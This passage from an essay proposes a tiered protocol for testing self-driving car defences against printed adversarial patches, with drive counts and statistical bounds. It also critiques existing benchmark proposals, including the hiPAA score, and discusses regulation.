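| Matched captures | 13 objects in three light levels, on two days | 78 slow passes, 2,340 photographs | How the defence affects detection of these prints, and whether the simulation is accurate at these distances |
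| Track | The worst hiding case and the worst appearing case, with controls | 406 drives | How often this car fails in the conditions driven |

**Simulation.** The first tier finds the conditions in which a defence is weakest. For instance, it might show that the large patch works best in low sun at 35 miles per hour. It can also vary factors that the plan holds fixed, such as camera height. Its results do not yet show how well real prints work.

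**Matched captures.** The 13 objects are the four standard patches, four adaptive ones and five controls: an unpatched sign, a random pattern in each of the two hiding sizes, a blank board and a board with a random pattern. A car drives slowly past each object and takes 30 photographs at fixed distances. Speed is not a variable at this stage. The first two arms use the same photographs, because the computer can run the detector on each one with and without the defence.

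If the distances fall into three ranges, the standard patches provide 240 photographs per range over the two days (4 patches × 3 light levels × 10 positions × 2 days). If the photographs were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the simulation would pass with an average error of up to 3 points. Using a fresh set of prints on the second day makes the photographs less alike and also tests the printing.

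**Track.** The track tests use the worst hiding case and the worst appearing case from the first two tiers. For each, the car makes 20 drives without the defence, 59 with it and 59 against the adaptive patch, for a total of 276 drives. If the attack succeeded in all 20 undefended drives, that would show an undefended success rate of at least 86%, which is precise enough for a baseline. Four controls with the defence running, at 20 drives each, add 80 drives.

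The remaining 50 drives check the selection. The organisers draw ten cells at random from those with a predicted success rate below 5% and drive each five times. If the prediction is right, two or more successes in five drives would happen only about 2% of the time. A cell where this happens gets the full 59 drives, and the laboratory must look for the reason.

The 406 drives are less than a tenth of the original 4,248 and would take about ten hours at the same pace. Both time estimates are optimistic, because a car driven at 35 miles per hour takes longer to turn around between drives than one driven at 5 on a rooftop. Driving less also limits what the laboratory can claim. If the attack never succeeds in 59 drives, the laboratory can claim a failure rate below 5% for that one case (a single success would raise the limit to 7.8%). For the conditions it didn't drive, it can only report results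 from the matched captures and the simulation, labelled as such.

Each defence needs its own adaptive patches, so the work grows with the number of defences compared. If the defences share the same worst cases, they can also share the 40 undefended drives, and each defence adds another 366. Testing ten defences would then take 3,700 drives and testing three would take 1,138, so it makes sense to track-test only the few that perform best on the matched captures.

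### Three existing proposals

Wong and colleagues propose a leaderboard for attacks and driving agents, which is the best existing template for the adaptive round. CARLA's standard scores already count lane violations and unfinished routes. A similar leaderboard compares CARLA agents on bias and environmental impact.

It would cover only the simulation tier, however, and the organisers would have to re-enable lighting on the patches. They should also keep their own archive, because the historical records of agents' performance on the CARLA Leaderboard disappeared when it moved to a new host in 2025. Wong and colleagues suggest extending the idea to Apollo and Autoware, which are closer to the software in real vehicles, but acknowledge that these take much more effort to set up.

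Gupta and Passerone concentrate on what to report, including accuracy, robustness to weather, attack success, safety outcomes such as collisions and emergency braking, and system limits such as delay and energy use. They ask for curves showing how performance falls as conditions worsen, instead of a single figure. They also ask for a stated number of trials and a statistical analysis. They would link the tests to events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle or an ambulance approaching.

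The list is thorough, and the scores above overlap with much of it. But its candidate resources are driving datasets and simulators, with no printed patches or matched captures, so a study could follow the whole protocol without any physical testing. The framework also covers stolen models and poisoned training data, which need quite different tests. It includes the SVL simulator, which LG stopped developing in 2022, showing that a benchmark can become outdated through its software as well as its attacks.

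Wei and colleagues propose a single score for physical attacks, hiPAA, in the 2024 version of their survey:

hiPAA = 0.3 · effectiveness + 0.2 · robustness + 0.2 · stealth + 0.1 · aesthetics + 0.1 · practicability + 0.1 · economy

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Effectiveness is the relative loss of accuracy under attack, taken from each attack's own paper. Thirty volunteers rated stealth, aesthetics and practicability. A single score makes it easy to compare attacks with different aims, and it includes factors that success rates don't measure, such as cost.

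The sum is misleading for choosing which attacks a car must withstand. AdvPatch, the original adversarial patch, has an effectiveness of 1.00, and a sticker on the camera lens has 0.49. Both have a hiPAA of 0.66 because the volunteers found the sticker much less conspicuous. The robustness part is even weaker, because it counts how many of six factors, such as distance and lighting, the attack's designers considered. An attack can therefore get the full robustness score without working well under any of them.

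Wei and colleagues recognise some of these limits, saying that the right weights depend on the situation, that accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, and that each task needs its own protocol. Their ratings would be more useful for the stealth entry condition, which a patch either meets or fails, so its appearance can't make up for a weak attack.

### Old patches, test-specific tuning and closed cars

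A fixed set of patches becomes outdated as detectors and defences change, so the patches can change every year. The parts of the benchmark that take the most work to agree on should last longer: how to make and measure a print, which distances to cover, which controls to include and how to count a failure. Keeping one or two old patches in each round would show whether a lower score comes from weaker defences or stronger attacks. Zheng and colleagues plan to update APDE, a digital benchmark, in a similar way by continuing to add attacks and defences.

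Developers may also tune a defence to the test, as carmakers have done with crash tests. In 2016 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for a frontal impact on the driver's side, and only one protected that side equally well. Some tuning does no harm, because a car tuned to brake for a standard dummy will usually brake for a person too, but a defence tuned to recognise 94 known patches may fail on a new one.

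Splitting the images into a training set and a test set, as APDE does, offers limited protection once both are public. The organisers could instead keep each year's patches secret until the results are out and then release everything. The adaptive round protects better, since its patches don't exist when the developers submit their defence. It needs capable attackers who are willing to take part, and the organisers would probably have to pay them.

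The hardest objection is that outsiders can't switch a commercial car's defences on and off. An independent laboratory could still drive a production car past the standard prints and publish how often it fails. Buyers could then compare cars, much as they do with Euro NCAP ratings.

Manufacturers can run all three arms themselves and report the results in the safety case. The approval authority could ask for the raw recordings and pick a few cells for the manufacturer to repeat in front of a witness. This would not require publishing the car's software or the patch that fools it.

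The rules don't require manufacturers to do so, but the UN working group has to keep the rules under review. GlobalAutoRegs lists the October 2026 papers for the next phase, one of which includes evidence for the safety case among the items that need further work in virtual, track and real-world testing. Regulators could add a patched sign to the guidance as an example long before they agreed on a pass mark.
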